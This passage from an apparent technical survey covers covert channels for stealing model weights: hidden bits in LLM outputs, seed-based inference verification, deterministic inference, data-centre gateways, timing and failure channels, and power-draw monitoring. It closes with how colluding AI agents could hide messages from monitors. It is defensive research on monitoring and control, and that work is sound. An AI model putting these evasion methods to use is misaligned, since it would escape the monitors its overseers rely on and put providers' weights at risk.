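bits per token, where H(D) is the entropy of the model's honest answers and E[L] is their average length in tokens. The compression results for chatbot conversations give a rough idea of its size. Specialised models shrank that text to 0.09 of its original size, or about 1.5 bits per token, and its entropy cannot be higher than that. A sender who is willing to write gibberish has far more room. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, like that of the Qwen3 models, a completely free choice carries log₂ 152,000, or about 17 bits per token.

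Inspecting the text more closely does not lower the limit much. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that, if basic cryptography works, messages can be hidden at close to the maximum rate without any efficient detector flagging the text much more often than it flags honest text. Their method may be slow, but the result rules out a general-purpose detector that works from the text alone. To lower the limit, a defender has to reduce the entropy, which inference verification does by fixing the seed.

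### What the seed leaves open

One kind of sampler lays all the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. If "mat" has probability 0.5, "sofa" 0.3 and "floor" 0.2, then "mat" covers the line from 0 to 0.5, "sofa" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "floor" the rest. The seed produces a number, say 0.62, and the sampler picks the token at that point, which is "sofa". This choice has about 1.5 bits of entropy for someone without the seed, but none for someone with the model, the prompt and the seed.

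Rounding differences between runs shift the boundaries slightly. This makes no difference at 0.62, but at 0.50001 one honest run might pick "sofa" and another "mat". The verifier has to accept both, so the choice between them can hide one bit.

Most inference software uses a different method, Gumbel-max sampling. It adds a random number generated from the seed to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Here too, there is a choice of token only when the highest totals are nearly equal.

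Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times to measure how often its answers diverge. They combined the answers into a tree that branches wherever two answers differ. At about 95% of points the tree continued with a single token, at about 5% with two, and at 0.2% with more. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machine, 99.8% of points had a single continuation. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from how large services run their models, which a provider can change.

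Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the seed to check whether a company is really serving the model it advertises. The verifier feeds the prompt and the answer to a trusted copy of the model, regenerates the random numbers and compares the total scores of two tokens:

δ = z(expected token) − z(received token).

Here z is a token's score plus its random number. δ is zero if the tokens match and usually small if they differ because of rounding, so a large value suggests that something is wrong. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched, and where they did not, there were typically only two or three alternatives. Averaging the scores over 300 tokens was enough to detect, almost without error, that a provider had stored the weights at only 4-bit precision.

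They also tested a method that compares fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which needed only two tokens to detect the same change. However, these fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, not that the sampler chose it. A provider could write any text, run the model over it and obtain a valid fingerprint. To limit hidden messages, the verifier has to check how the tokens were chosen.

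This check takes less computing time than generating the answer, because the model writes one token at a time, while the verifier already has the whole answer and can process every position in one pass. The verifier typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as the model generates.

### The security game

To prove a limit on theft through answers, Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft as a game. The attacker controls both the server that writes the answers and a receiver outside, and the two can agree on a method beforehand. The game then has four steps:

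1. The server receives a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights, and a random seed.
2. It produces an answer of up to ℓ tokens.
3. The verifier examines the answer and the seed. If it flags the answer, the attacker loses.
4. Otherwise, the receiver reads the answer and tries to reconstruct the string. The attacker wins only if every bit is right.

Treating the weights as a random string assumes they cannot be compressed. Real weights can be compressed somewhat, so n should be their compressed size.

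A verifier is (α, ε)-secure if it flags honest answers with probability at most α and no attacker can beat a blind guess by more than ε. A blind guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The receiver knows the seed in one version of the game but not in a stricter version.

The game assumes that information can leave only through the answers, so it leaves out timing signals, theft through a developer's laptop and physical theft. A trusted system has to log every prompt, answer and seed, and no answer may leave without a matching request. The verifier can check a random sample of the log, provided the attacker cannot predict which answers the verifier will check.

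The paper is inconsistent about who controls the seed. Its main text allows outside attackers to choose seeds and sampler settings. An appendix requires a trusted source of randomness that attackers cannot influence, and warns that the guarantees "degrade sharply" without one. The bounds depend on the appendix's assumption, because the choice of seed could itself carry information.

The verification server also has to run untampered code, and an attacker who has taken over the inference servers may well try to take it over too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating it and letting only its decisions out. It can run simple, slow code because it does not have to keep up with customer requests. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the trusted server, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes per token to prove the output of a 7-billion-parameter model.

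If the provider sends answers before checking them, even a perfect verifier can only detect a theft already in progress. To block suspicious answers, the provider would have to hold each one until it passed the check, which would delay responses to every customer.

### The tokens a verifier would accept

The verifier gives each token a "fixed-seed sampling likelihood" (FSSL), the probability that an honest server with the same prompt and seed would have picked that token, given the usual rounding differences. In the earlier example, with the number 0.50001, "sofa" and "mat" would each score around one half and "floor" close to zero.

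Measuring this probability directly would take many runs for every token. The verifier instead runs the model once, assumes that the rounding errors follow a bell curve, and calculates how likely the received token was to come out on top. It accepts any token whose likelihood reaches a threshold τ. At position t, the accepted tokens form the set

A_t = {i : FSSL_t(i) ≥ τ}.

If this set has only one member, the sender has no choice and can convey nothing. Two members allow one bit, four allow two bits, and so on. The most that an accepted answer can hide is therefore

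Σ log₂|A_t|,

added up over all its positions. Suppose that a 500-token answer has ten positions with two acceptable tokens and no choice anywhere else. It can hide at most ten bits, or 0.02 bits per token. A free choice of tokens would have allowed about 8,600 bits.

This limit does not depend on how the sender encodes the data. It assumes every accepted token is equally usable, so a real sender would probably achieve less. Raising the threshold shrinks the sets of accepted tokens, but the verifier then flags more honestly generated tokens.

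### What the theorems establish

Theorem 5.1, the most general result, applies even if the receiver knows the seed. It considers whole answers instead of single tokens. Let r be the highest average "surprise" the verifier allows, in bits per token. An answer of ℓ tokens then passes only if an honest server would produce it with a probability of at least 2^(−ℓr). Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓr) different answers can pass. The attacker's advantage over a blind guess is therefore

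ε ≤ (2^(ℓr) − 1) / 2ⁿ.

At r = 0.1, for example, at most 2⁵⁰ different 500-token answers can pass, so each can carry at most 50 bits. Rinberg and colleagues expect that a carefully designed sender could come close to this limit.

The theorem also bounds the false-alarm rate by α = |V|^ℓ · 2^(−ℓr), where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. This bound is of no practical use because, with 152,000 tokens, α is greater than 1 unless r is above 17 bits per token, and at that setting the verifier would let almost anything through. The false-alarm rate has to be measured on honest traffic instead.

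Theorem 5.3 gives a lower limit under stronger assumptions. It supposes that the verifier accepts q tokens at a fraction p of positions, chosen independently, and only one token everywhere else. The limit per token is then

r′ = (p + δ) log₂ q,

where δ is a safety margin that can be as small as one likes. The attacker's advantage is

ε = (2^(ℓr′) − 1) / 2ⁿ + e^(−O(ℓ)).

The last term accounts for the chance that the server finds an answer with unusually many open positions, and it shrinks quickly as answers get longer. Rinberg and colleagues suggest rough values of p = 0.02 and q = 2, which give just over 0.02 bits per token.

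This result requires that the receiver not know the seed, that the seed contain more bits than the answer could carry if every token were chosen freely, and that each random number depend on the tokens before it. The server must also have too little time to try many alternative answers, which the provider can ensure by setting a minimum writing speed. Rinberg and colleagues call the model of p and q a simplification. Open positions may cluster, and some prompts may produce more of them than others.

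Theorem 5.2 is supposed to be stronger still. It requires the server to commit to each token before a trusted system releases the next random number. As printed, however, its limit is

r′ = log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(q − 1),

where h is the same function as in Shannon's formula for the binary symmetric channel. With p = 0.02 and q = 2, this comes to 1 − h(0.98), or about 0.86 bits per token. That is some 40 times weaker than Theorem 5.3, even though it demands more of the provider.

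The cause seems to be a confusion between random symbols and wrong ones. The proof describes a channel in which 98% of the symbols are random, but the formula is for one in which 98% are wrong. With only two symbols, a receiver can read a channel that is nearly always wrong by flipping each symbol. A random symbol is right half the time, so 98% random symbols means 49% wrong ones, for which the formula gives about 0.0003 bits. That may be the intended result, but the printed theorem does not establish it.

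### Measuring the limit on real models

Rinberg and colleagues tested the verifier on 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters each generated up to 500 tokens per prompt. The temperature was 1, which allowed considerable variation in word choice. The verifier had the seed.

On the largest model, even honestly chosen tokens received the worst possible likelihood score about 0.1% of the time. But most of the tokens the models chose were among the 16 they rated most likely before any random numbers were used. The researchers therefore added each token's rank in that order as a second test, which gave three labels.

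| Label | Likelihood | Rank | Hidden bits counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | At or above the threshold | Any | log₂ of the number of accepted tokens |
| Suspicious | Below the threshold | In the top R | log₂ R |
| Dangerous | Below the threshold | Outside the top R | About 17 |

With R = 8, a suspicious token counts as three bits. At every false-alarm rate, the rank test reduced the possible leak or left it unchanged.

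For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, the possible leak fell below 0.5% of the maximum, which would make a theft more than 200 times slower. The abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 0.01% for this result. An appendix mentions a 0.1% rate only to illustrate a looser setting, which might leave just under 1 bit per token.

Both figures are rates per token. At 0.01%, nearly 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm if errors are independent. The rate also counts only tokens labelled dangerous. The settings behind the main result allow the verifier to label up to another 0.5% of tokens suspicious, which is two or three tokens in a 500-token answer. A provider could not investigate every flagged token, so it would have to combine evidence from many answers.

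The slowdown of more than 200 times also assumes that the sender could otherwise leak the maximum of 17 bits per token. That requires the freedom to write any tokens, including gibberish that customers would complain about. A sender who has to write plausible text is already limited to roughly 1.5 bits per token. Verification reduces this to about 0.085 bits, a slowdown of about 18 times. That is still useful, but a provider that expects a careful thief should plan for 18 times rather than 200.

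The prompts were ordinary conversations, and other traffic may leave more room for hidden data. The verifier performed slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) found a slowdown of only 60 to 118 times under adversarial conditions, roughly half the original figure or less.

The experiment also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely proposal, even if the large model would have picked another token. A verifier for these versions would have to accept more tokens too, unless it also checked the small model's proposals.

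### Why 200 days and three days are both right

A percentage does not show how long a theft would take. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, who design equipment for monitoring data centres under possible international agreements, converted it into an absolute rate. They multiplied 0.5% by 17 bits and rounded the result up to 0.1 bits per token. They then assumed a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each writing 2,000 tokens a second:

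200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At 40 megabits per second, a thief could copy out a 1-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) in 200,000 seconds (about 2.3 days). Rinberg and colleagues write that a theft that would have taken two days now takes over a year, a 200-fold slowdown.

Both calculations are correct, because they assume very different amounts of text. The time a theft takes is

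T = B / (N × b),

where B is the size of the weights in bits, N is the number of tokens the service writes per day and b is the number of hidden bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues assume a terabyte of text a day, which could carry out a 1-terabyte model in about a day without verification. The cluster in the other calculation would write about 35 trillion tokens a day, or 69 terabytes at two bytes per token. Without verification, a thief who could send any tokens would need only about 20 minutes to extract the model from it. Making that 200 times slower still gives less than three days.

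Cankaya and colleagues describe their figure as a worst case, in which every GPU is fully busy and the attacker controls every answer. It is about 40 times the output of OpenAI's developer service in October 2025, assuming a tenth of the tokens the service processed were output. At OpenAI's volume, leaking 0.1 bits per token would release a terabyte in about three months.

For a provider, the useful figure is therefore the number of hidden bits per second that its traffic allows. This number grows with that traffic even if the verifier stays equally good. At 40 million bits per second, it would be 400,000 times the rate considered high in the Orange Book's guideline. A provider that can neither send less text nor accept the risk of a slower theft has to reduce the hidden bits per token.

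### Making inference repeatable

The remaining 0.1 bits per token can be hidden because the verifier has to tolerate rounding differences. If the server and the verifier always rounded identically, only one token would be acceptable at each position, and every term in Σ log₂|A_t| would be zero. If rounding differences were reduced until two tokens were acceptable at only 0.2% of positions, the large cluster could hide 0.8 million bits per second, and leaking a terabyte would take about 116 days.

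The rounding differences arise because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives zero, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the order of additions varies mainly because batch sizes change. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU divides up long sums. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many people had assumed that the main cause was GPU cores finishing their work at unpredictable times. However, the calculations a model performs when it writes almost never leave the order to chance, and a server that receives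 exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same results.

The remedy is a set of "batch-invariant" kernels, small GPU programs that add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Before the change, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. Afterwards, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Batch-invariant kernels are somewhat slower, especially when a batch is small. A standard kernel would split each sum among the GPU's idle cores, but that changes the order of addition, so a batch-invariant kernel may have to leave them idle. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used inference engine, gained a deterministic mode based on this work.

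*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole system with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek had to give up the standard way of spreading one request's attention calculations over several parts of the GPU. It replaced this with two kernels, one for a full GPU and one for leftover work, that add numbers in the same order. It also replaced Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication, and says its version matches or beats the usual technique in most major scenarios.

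DeepSeek built repeatable inference into its model to make training easier to debug and to keep training consistent with inference, not to prevent theft. The description gives no overall figure for the slowdown, but it shows that a company can do this in a leading open-weight model, not only in research demonstrations.

### How repeatable the current systems are

A verifier needs more than batch invariance. The verifier processes an answer in one pass, while the server generated it token by token, and the two methods can round differently. Servers also split long prompts into chunks and reuse stored calculations from earlier requests, which can also change the rounding.

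Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular engine, for all these variations. They compared every next-token score bit for bit. The table shows two of their four tests, each with two choices of software for the attention calculations.

| Engine and attention software | Llama 3.1 8B, batch size | Llama 3.1 8B, one pass or token by token | Gemma 3 4B, batch size | Gemma 3 4B, one pass or token by token |
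|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, Triton | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 242 of 296 | 192 of 384 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 206 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, Triton | 296 of 296 | 3 of 384 | 256 of 296 | 3 of 384 |
| Vosti, Triton | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |

Most of the production modes worked perfectly on the Llama model, but none did on Gemma. A provider therefore cannot switch on a deterministic mode and assume that an exact check will work, but has to test its own model with its own settings. The results do not measure how much data an answer could hide, because a mismatch here may be only a difference in the last digit of a single score, which rarely changes the token.

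Vosti, the researchers' own engine, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It fixes the choice of kernels in advance and runs only approved configurations. Machine-checked proofs show that batching, chunking and reusing stored work cannot change the scores, but they assume that the software that translates the kernels for the GPU is correct.

On an Nvidia H200, Vosti generated 1.36 to 3.19 times as many tokens per second as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. But it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the default modes of both engines, so a provider using it would need more GPUs to serve the same customers.

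*LLM-42* (2026) reduces the slowdown by making only selected requests repeatable and running the rest at full speed. This works well for a customer who occasionally needs to reproduce a result. It is much less useful to a provider guarding its weights, because a compromised server could hide data in any answer and the provider would want to be able to check them all.

### Mixed hardware

Thinking Machines Lab notes that even a perfectly repeatable engine may give different results on a different type of GPU or software version. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where services use several types of GPU. When they allowed for the differences between Nvidia's A100 and H200 GPUs, small changes to Qwen3-30B's settings became harder to detect. A verifier that has to accept results from both chips also leaves more room for hidden data.

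Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the operator log the contents of each batch, the software versions and how it divided the work among GPUs. The verifier could then repeat the calculation on identical hardware or emulate that hardware in software. Emulation would remove the need to keep matching chips, but researchers have so far modelled only individual GPU components this way, not whole inference systems.

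A provider can also take the final choice of token away from the server. Rinberg and colleagues propose a fixed rule for near ties, such as picking the alphabetically first token. The verifier could apply the same rule and so accept fewer tokens. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the server send the scores of about 50 likely tokens to a trusted device, which would add enough noise to drown out the rounding differences and then pick the token. They estimate that this would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds, but they have not tested whether it removes the hidden channel without making the answers worse.

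## Timing, packet headers and failures at the cluster's edge

Whoever controls the servers can hide signals in how answers are sent. Checking the text would not reveal these signals, because every answer could still be exactly what the model should have written. Networks carry data in packets, each with a header containing addresses and other delivery details. Those in control of the servers can choose when packets leave and in what order, and can set some header fields. They can also vary physical properties of the light in a fibre, such as its polarisation, or make selected requests appear to fail. Someone watching the traffic outside the cluster could read these signals.

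Packet headers alone have room for many hidden bits. A server that opens a connection typically picks its port, a number that identifies its end of the connection, from about 28,000 options, so the choice can encode almost 15 bits. The connection's starting sequence number, which helps the receiver put packets in order, can encode another 32. Cankaya and colleagues therefore build their data-centre gateway around an active warden, a device that rewrites passing traffic and changes its timing to remove places where data could be hidden.

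The gateway is meant for international agreements on AI, where a data centre's operator and the inspector may distrust each other. The inspector wants to know that no results of undeclared computation are leaving the data centre, and the operator wants to keep customers' data and model weights secret. A company protecting its own weights has an easier task because it can install a warden it trusts. But a thief who has taken over its servers would have the same channels as a dishonest operator, so the capacity estimates are also relevant to theft.

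### How the gateway works

All traffic between the cluster and the outside world has to pass through the gateway. Before any packets arrive, the gateway prepares random numbers for the header fields. The warden can set padding to zero, but ports and sequence numbers have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who guesses them may be able to hijack a connection.

If either side controlled the random numbers, it could hide messages in them, so each side supplies its own generator. Both generators commit to a value before revealing it, and the gateway combines the two values bit by bit. The result is random if at least one side chose its value at random. The warden has to use the numbers in a fixed order so that it can't pick the ones that suit it.

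When a packet arrives, the warden replaces the free header fields and records the change in a table, so that replies still reach the right place. If it adds 5,000 to a connection's starting sequence number, for example, it has to add 5,000 to every later sequence number in that direction and subtract 5,000 from the acknowledgements that come back. The warden then holds the packet and releases it on a fixed schedule.

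The warden sends out new light instead of passing on the original. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a similar device that converts light into an electrical signal and back, which removes hidden modulation from the original light.

The warden does not change the content of the packets. Another processor computes a hash of that content, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Only the hashes go to the inspector, and the operator keeps the data. If the inspector later challenges a hash, the operator must submit the matching data to a separate secure facility, which reruns the computation. The inspector can challenge a random sample instead of checking every record.

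Hashes of very short messages would reveal the messages. If each hash covered one token, the inspector could hash a whole vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens and match every hash to its token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess any plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

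Storage is a smaller problem. In the worst case considered, 100,000 GPUs send every token in its own 200-byte wrapper, and a year of output fills about 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The design relies on passive splitters, which divide the light in a fibre and give each side a copy of the signal. The splitters contain no electronics and both sides can inspect them, so neither has to trust the other's chips. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

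| Part | Purpose | Whom each side has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Passive splitters | Let each side check the other's devices | Both sides rely on optical parts that both can inspect |
| Number generators | Stop either side from choosing header values | Each side trusts its own generator |
| Active warden | Removes free header fields, timing signals and hidden modulation | Neither side has to trust it, because both can check its output |
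| Hash processor | Commits the operator to the content | The inspector trusts it, and the operator recomputes the hashes |
| Re-timer for the hashes | Stops the hash processor from signalling to the inspector | The operator trusts it, and the inspector checks its output |

The inspector's equipment could still leak one bit of the operator's secrets with each deliberate fault. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

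### Timing and packet order

A fixed release schedule does not remove every timing signal. Suppose the warden collects packets for 10 milliseconds at a time on a link that carries 100 gigabits per second. With packets of about 200 bytes, each window can hold up to 625,000. A dishonest operator could signal by varying the number of packets in each window, conveying up to log₂ 625,000, or about 19 bits. At 100 windows a second, that is about 1,900 bits per second. Sending out a 1-terabyte model at this rate would take more than 130 years.

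Packet order can carry far more, because the operator controls all the connections and can choose how to interleave their packets. Cankaya and colleagues call this the dominant timing channel but do not quantify it. Ten packets from ten different connections can leave in 3.6 million orders, so their order can carry almost 22 bits, more than the total packet count in a window can carry.

To close both channels, the warden would send a fixed number of packets per connection in each window and choose the order of the connections itself. The stream then looks the same whatever the operator does, except that the operator can still signal by opening and closing connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect this remaining channel to be much smaller, but do not estimate its capacity.

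An older study of a campus network shows how such a leak depends on the schedule. Venkatraman and Newman-Wolfe, in *Capacity Estimation and Auditability of Network Covert Channels*, proposed that every computer send every other computer the same number of packets, with dummy packets to make up the difference. A schedule that never changes leaks nothing, but it cannot respond to demand. If the schedule can change once per cycle, the capacity is

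C = log₂ M / T,

where M is the number of schedules the sender can bring about and T is the length of a cycle in seconds.

The network had 25 computers, and each cycle lasted one minute. At average load, a sender could choose among 416 schedules without changing the traffic enough to trigger an audit. This choice conveyed about 9 bits per cycle, or 0.15 bits per second. Allowing only large changes left the sender with five schedules and reduced the capacity to 0.05 bits per second, but also made the network slower to respond to demand. The dummy packets and rerouting quadrupled the traffic.

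An AI service would probably leak faster than this, because customers open and close connections much more often than once a minute. By the same formula, handling these changes in longer cycles would reduce the leak, but customers would wait longer for a connection.

### Faked failures

A server can also signal by breaking off an answer and blaming a fault. To estimate the capacity of this channel, Cankaya and colleagues start from Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. They found no such figures for inference. At the same rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. If answers are up to 8,000 tokens long, the point where one breaks off conveys up to log₂ 8,000, or about 13 bits. The total is

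96 × 13 = 1,248 bits a day,

or about 1 kbit. A 1-terabyte model would take more than 17 million years to leave this way, but a 256-bit key would take about five hours.

This estimate counts only where the answers break off, but the operator could also choose which answers fail. At full capacity, the cluster would write more than four billion answers of that length a day, and choosing which 96 of them fail would raise the total to about 4 kbit. The estimate also leaves out failures that the operator might be able to blame on software errors.

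The inspector can check the records for suspicious failure rates. The warden could also add fake failures, which would mask the signal but spoil some customers' answers. For weight theft, these channels matter much less than the words in the answers, which could secretly carry 40 megabits per second in a cluster of this size.

### What exists so far

Nobody has validated the full design on hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python at about 39 megabits per second and otherwise rely on precedents for the individual parts. For example, stock exchanges use network taps to record and timestamp trading traffic.

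The most advanced active warden that Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network switch. A treaty would probably need a purpose-made device with the warden's logic in its circuits, and nobody has built one. It is also unclear how to raise a secure alarm when the two sides' processors disagree. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calls for demonstrations and pilots, starting with a data centre that runs only inference.

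The gateway does not limit incoming hidden information. Customers can write whatever they like in a prompt, so an outsider could send data or instructions to a hidden program. A warden could reword prompts while preserving their meaning, but this might make the answers worse.

### Paths around the network

The gateway works only if data has no other way out. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists physical paths that bypass it. They include radio waves, electrical signals in power cables, sound in air, metal and cooling water, and optical fibre hidden inside other objects. Some of these paths can carry megabits per second with dedicated equipment. Heat and magnetic fields can also carry signals, but only slowly, so the survey proposes no defences against them.

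Noise limits the capacity of all these channels. For a channel that uses a range of frequencies B, in hertz, the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Filters on power cables have to let the mains current through, and commercial ones typically also pass some higher frequencies. If a cable passes 10,000 hertz and the signal is as strong as the noise, it can carry up to 10,000 bits per second. A unit of eight server racks has 64 such cables, which could together carry 640,000. If the inspector added enough noise to make it 100 times stronger than the signal, the limit would fall to about 144 bits per second per cable.

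MIRI aims to keep the leak to a few kilobits per second, because eliminating it would cost much more. It proposes metal enclosures, filters, jamming, sensors and surprise inspections. At 5,000 bits per second, leaking a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would take more than three years, while leaking a 256-bit key would take about a twentieth of a second. The parts for eight racks would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000, less than 1% of the racks' price, though guards and destructive inspections would add to this. The proposal comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has built a prototype or tried to defeat one.

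### Hidden computation and power draw

An operator could also run secret computations whose result is only a few bits long. Cankaya and colleagues think that blocking every bit is probably futile, so an inspector would also have to check what the chips are doing. The inspector might do this by measuring the chips' power draw, because every operation uses energy and the operator's software cannot alter a meter installed outside the chips.

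Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation such a meter could miss. The meter can miss work because operations use different amounts of energy. On Nvidia A100 GPUs, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format. If the declared work uses less energy than the inspector has to allow for, the operator can use the difference for hidden work.

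The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Let h be the fraction of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. As a fraction of the same capacity, the hidden work cannot exceed either of these limits:

energy: h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b

time: (1 − h) × γ

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and γ is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones.

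Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the inspector could at least confirm the number format of the declared work. Under that assumption, their measurements give an energy limit of about 2.14h + 0.26 and a time limit of 2(1 − h). Both limits equal 1.16 at h = 0.42. The inspector therefore cannot use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work in a simpler number format can run twice as fast.

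This is a worst case in which every uncertainty favours the operator. In an actual test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

The bound would fall to 0.34 if the inspector could rerun the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed. Further assumptions about the type of hidden work and the chip's idle power would reduce it to 0.059. But inspectors currently have no reliable way to learn the clock speed, and without it the bound stays at about 1. The measurements came from the built-in sensor of one GPU model, and the study gives no bound for a whole data centre.

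The pattern of power use over time reveals more about the kind of work running. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that an H200 GPU drew while idle or running a small language model, and fitted a detector to flag anything else. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

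These results depend on reference recordings that cover every declared activity and nothing else. If the inspector forgets to record a declared activity, false alarms may reveal the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson tested only hidden training and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. Hidden inference would probably look much like the declared inference that the detector accepts, and a day of faked failures could carry hundreds of yes-or-no answers from that hidden inference.

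## What one AI agent can hide in a message to another

The gateway at a data centre's edge can replace values in packet headers because nobody needs the originals, but AI agents that work together need each other's messages, so their designers have to let the text through. The policy forbids only a second meaning that the text may have for a receiver who knows how to read it.

Two of the earlier methods don't detect signals hidden in messages between agents. An analyst using the shared resource matrix marks the path between the agents as legal and doesn't examine the messages sent over it. Inference verification catches a server that tampers with the model's answers, but if the model itself is signalling, a rerun on a trusted machine will reproduce the signal word for word and find no mismatch.

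A message cannot hide more information than its own entropy, but colluding agents may need only a small part of that capacity. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports that regulations and company policies for agents assume that people can understand what agents write to each other. A hidden message breaks that assumption even when the text is easy to read.

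### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described this situation as a story about two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters but reads every one, and will stop the correspondence if anything looks suspicious. The prisoners need to convey the plan in letters that seem innocent.

A passive warden only reads the letters, as a monitor does with agents' messages. An active warden also changes them, as the data-centre gateway does with packets.

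Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the passive warden's job as a statistical test. The warden has to decide whether a message comes from the distribution of ordinary messages, P_C, or from the distribution of messages with hidden content, P_S. Cachin measures the security of a hiding method by the divergence between the two:

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x)).

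This is also the mismatch penalty in text compression. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

Suppose an office blind is normally up on nine days out of ten, at random, and an employee uses it to signal a reporter. The table compares three ways of doing so. Its last column comes from a general limit on statistical tests. If a test wrongly flags a share α of honest employees and catches a share p of signalling ones, then

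α log₂(α/p) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/(1 − p)) ≤ D,

where D is the total divergence over everything the warden has seen. The table assumes independent days and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Days with the blind up | Most it can carry (bits per day) | Divergence (bits per day) | Most a test could catch after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as usual | 0.47 | 0 | 5% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.05 | 42% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 98% |

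An employee who wants to send the full bit per day has to raise the blind on half the days, and an employer who keeps records could notice within two weeks. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, a 2026 paper, applies the same trade-off to AI agents, which can make coordination harder to detect only by sending less hidden information. It adds that agents have more ways to hide information than a fixed medium offers, because they can vary their messages, timing and tool use.

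In the first row of the table, the blind goes up exactly as often as usual, so the test flags signalling employees no more often than honest ones. But the blind carries almost half a bit per day.

### What a monitor can learn from text alone

*Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) calls a hiding method perfectly secure if messages with hidden content have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones. No statistical test can then reliably detect the hidden content. Cachin had already shown that such methods exist if ordinary messages meet certain conditions.

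A bigger model or more training data will therefore not help a monitor that sees only text. Whatever rule the monitor uses, it will flag messages with hidden content as often as messages without it, so it can catch every hidden message only by blocking all messages.

However, the result holds only if the sender reproduces the ordinary distribution exactly and the hidden message looks random to anyone without the shared key. A language model makes the first condition easier to meet, because it computes the probabilities of its own text. The proof doesn't cover an active warden that rewrites messages, or a monitor that can see more than the text, such as an agent's tool calls or private data.

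*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) examines what a passive monitor could certify without knowing which private record lay behind each message. The monitor is given nearly everything else, including the exact frequency of every message, how an honest agent would behave, and which attacks to expect.

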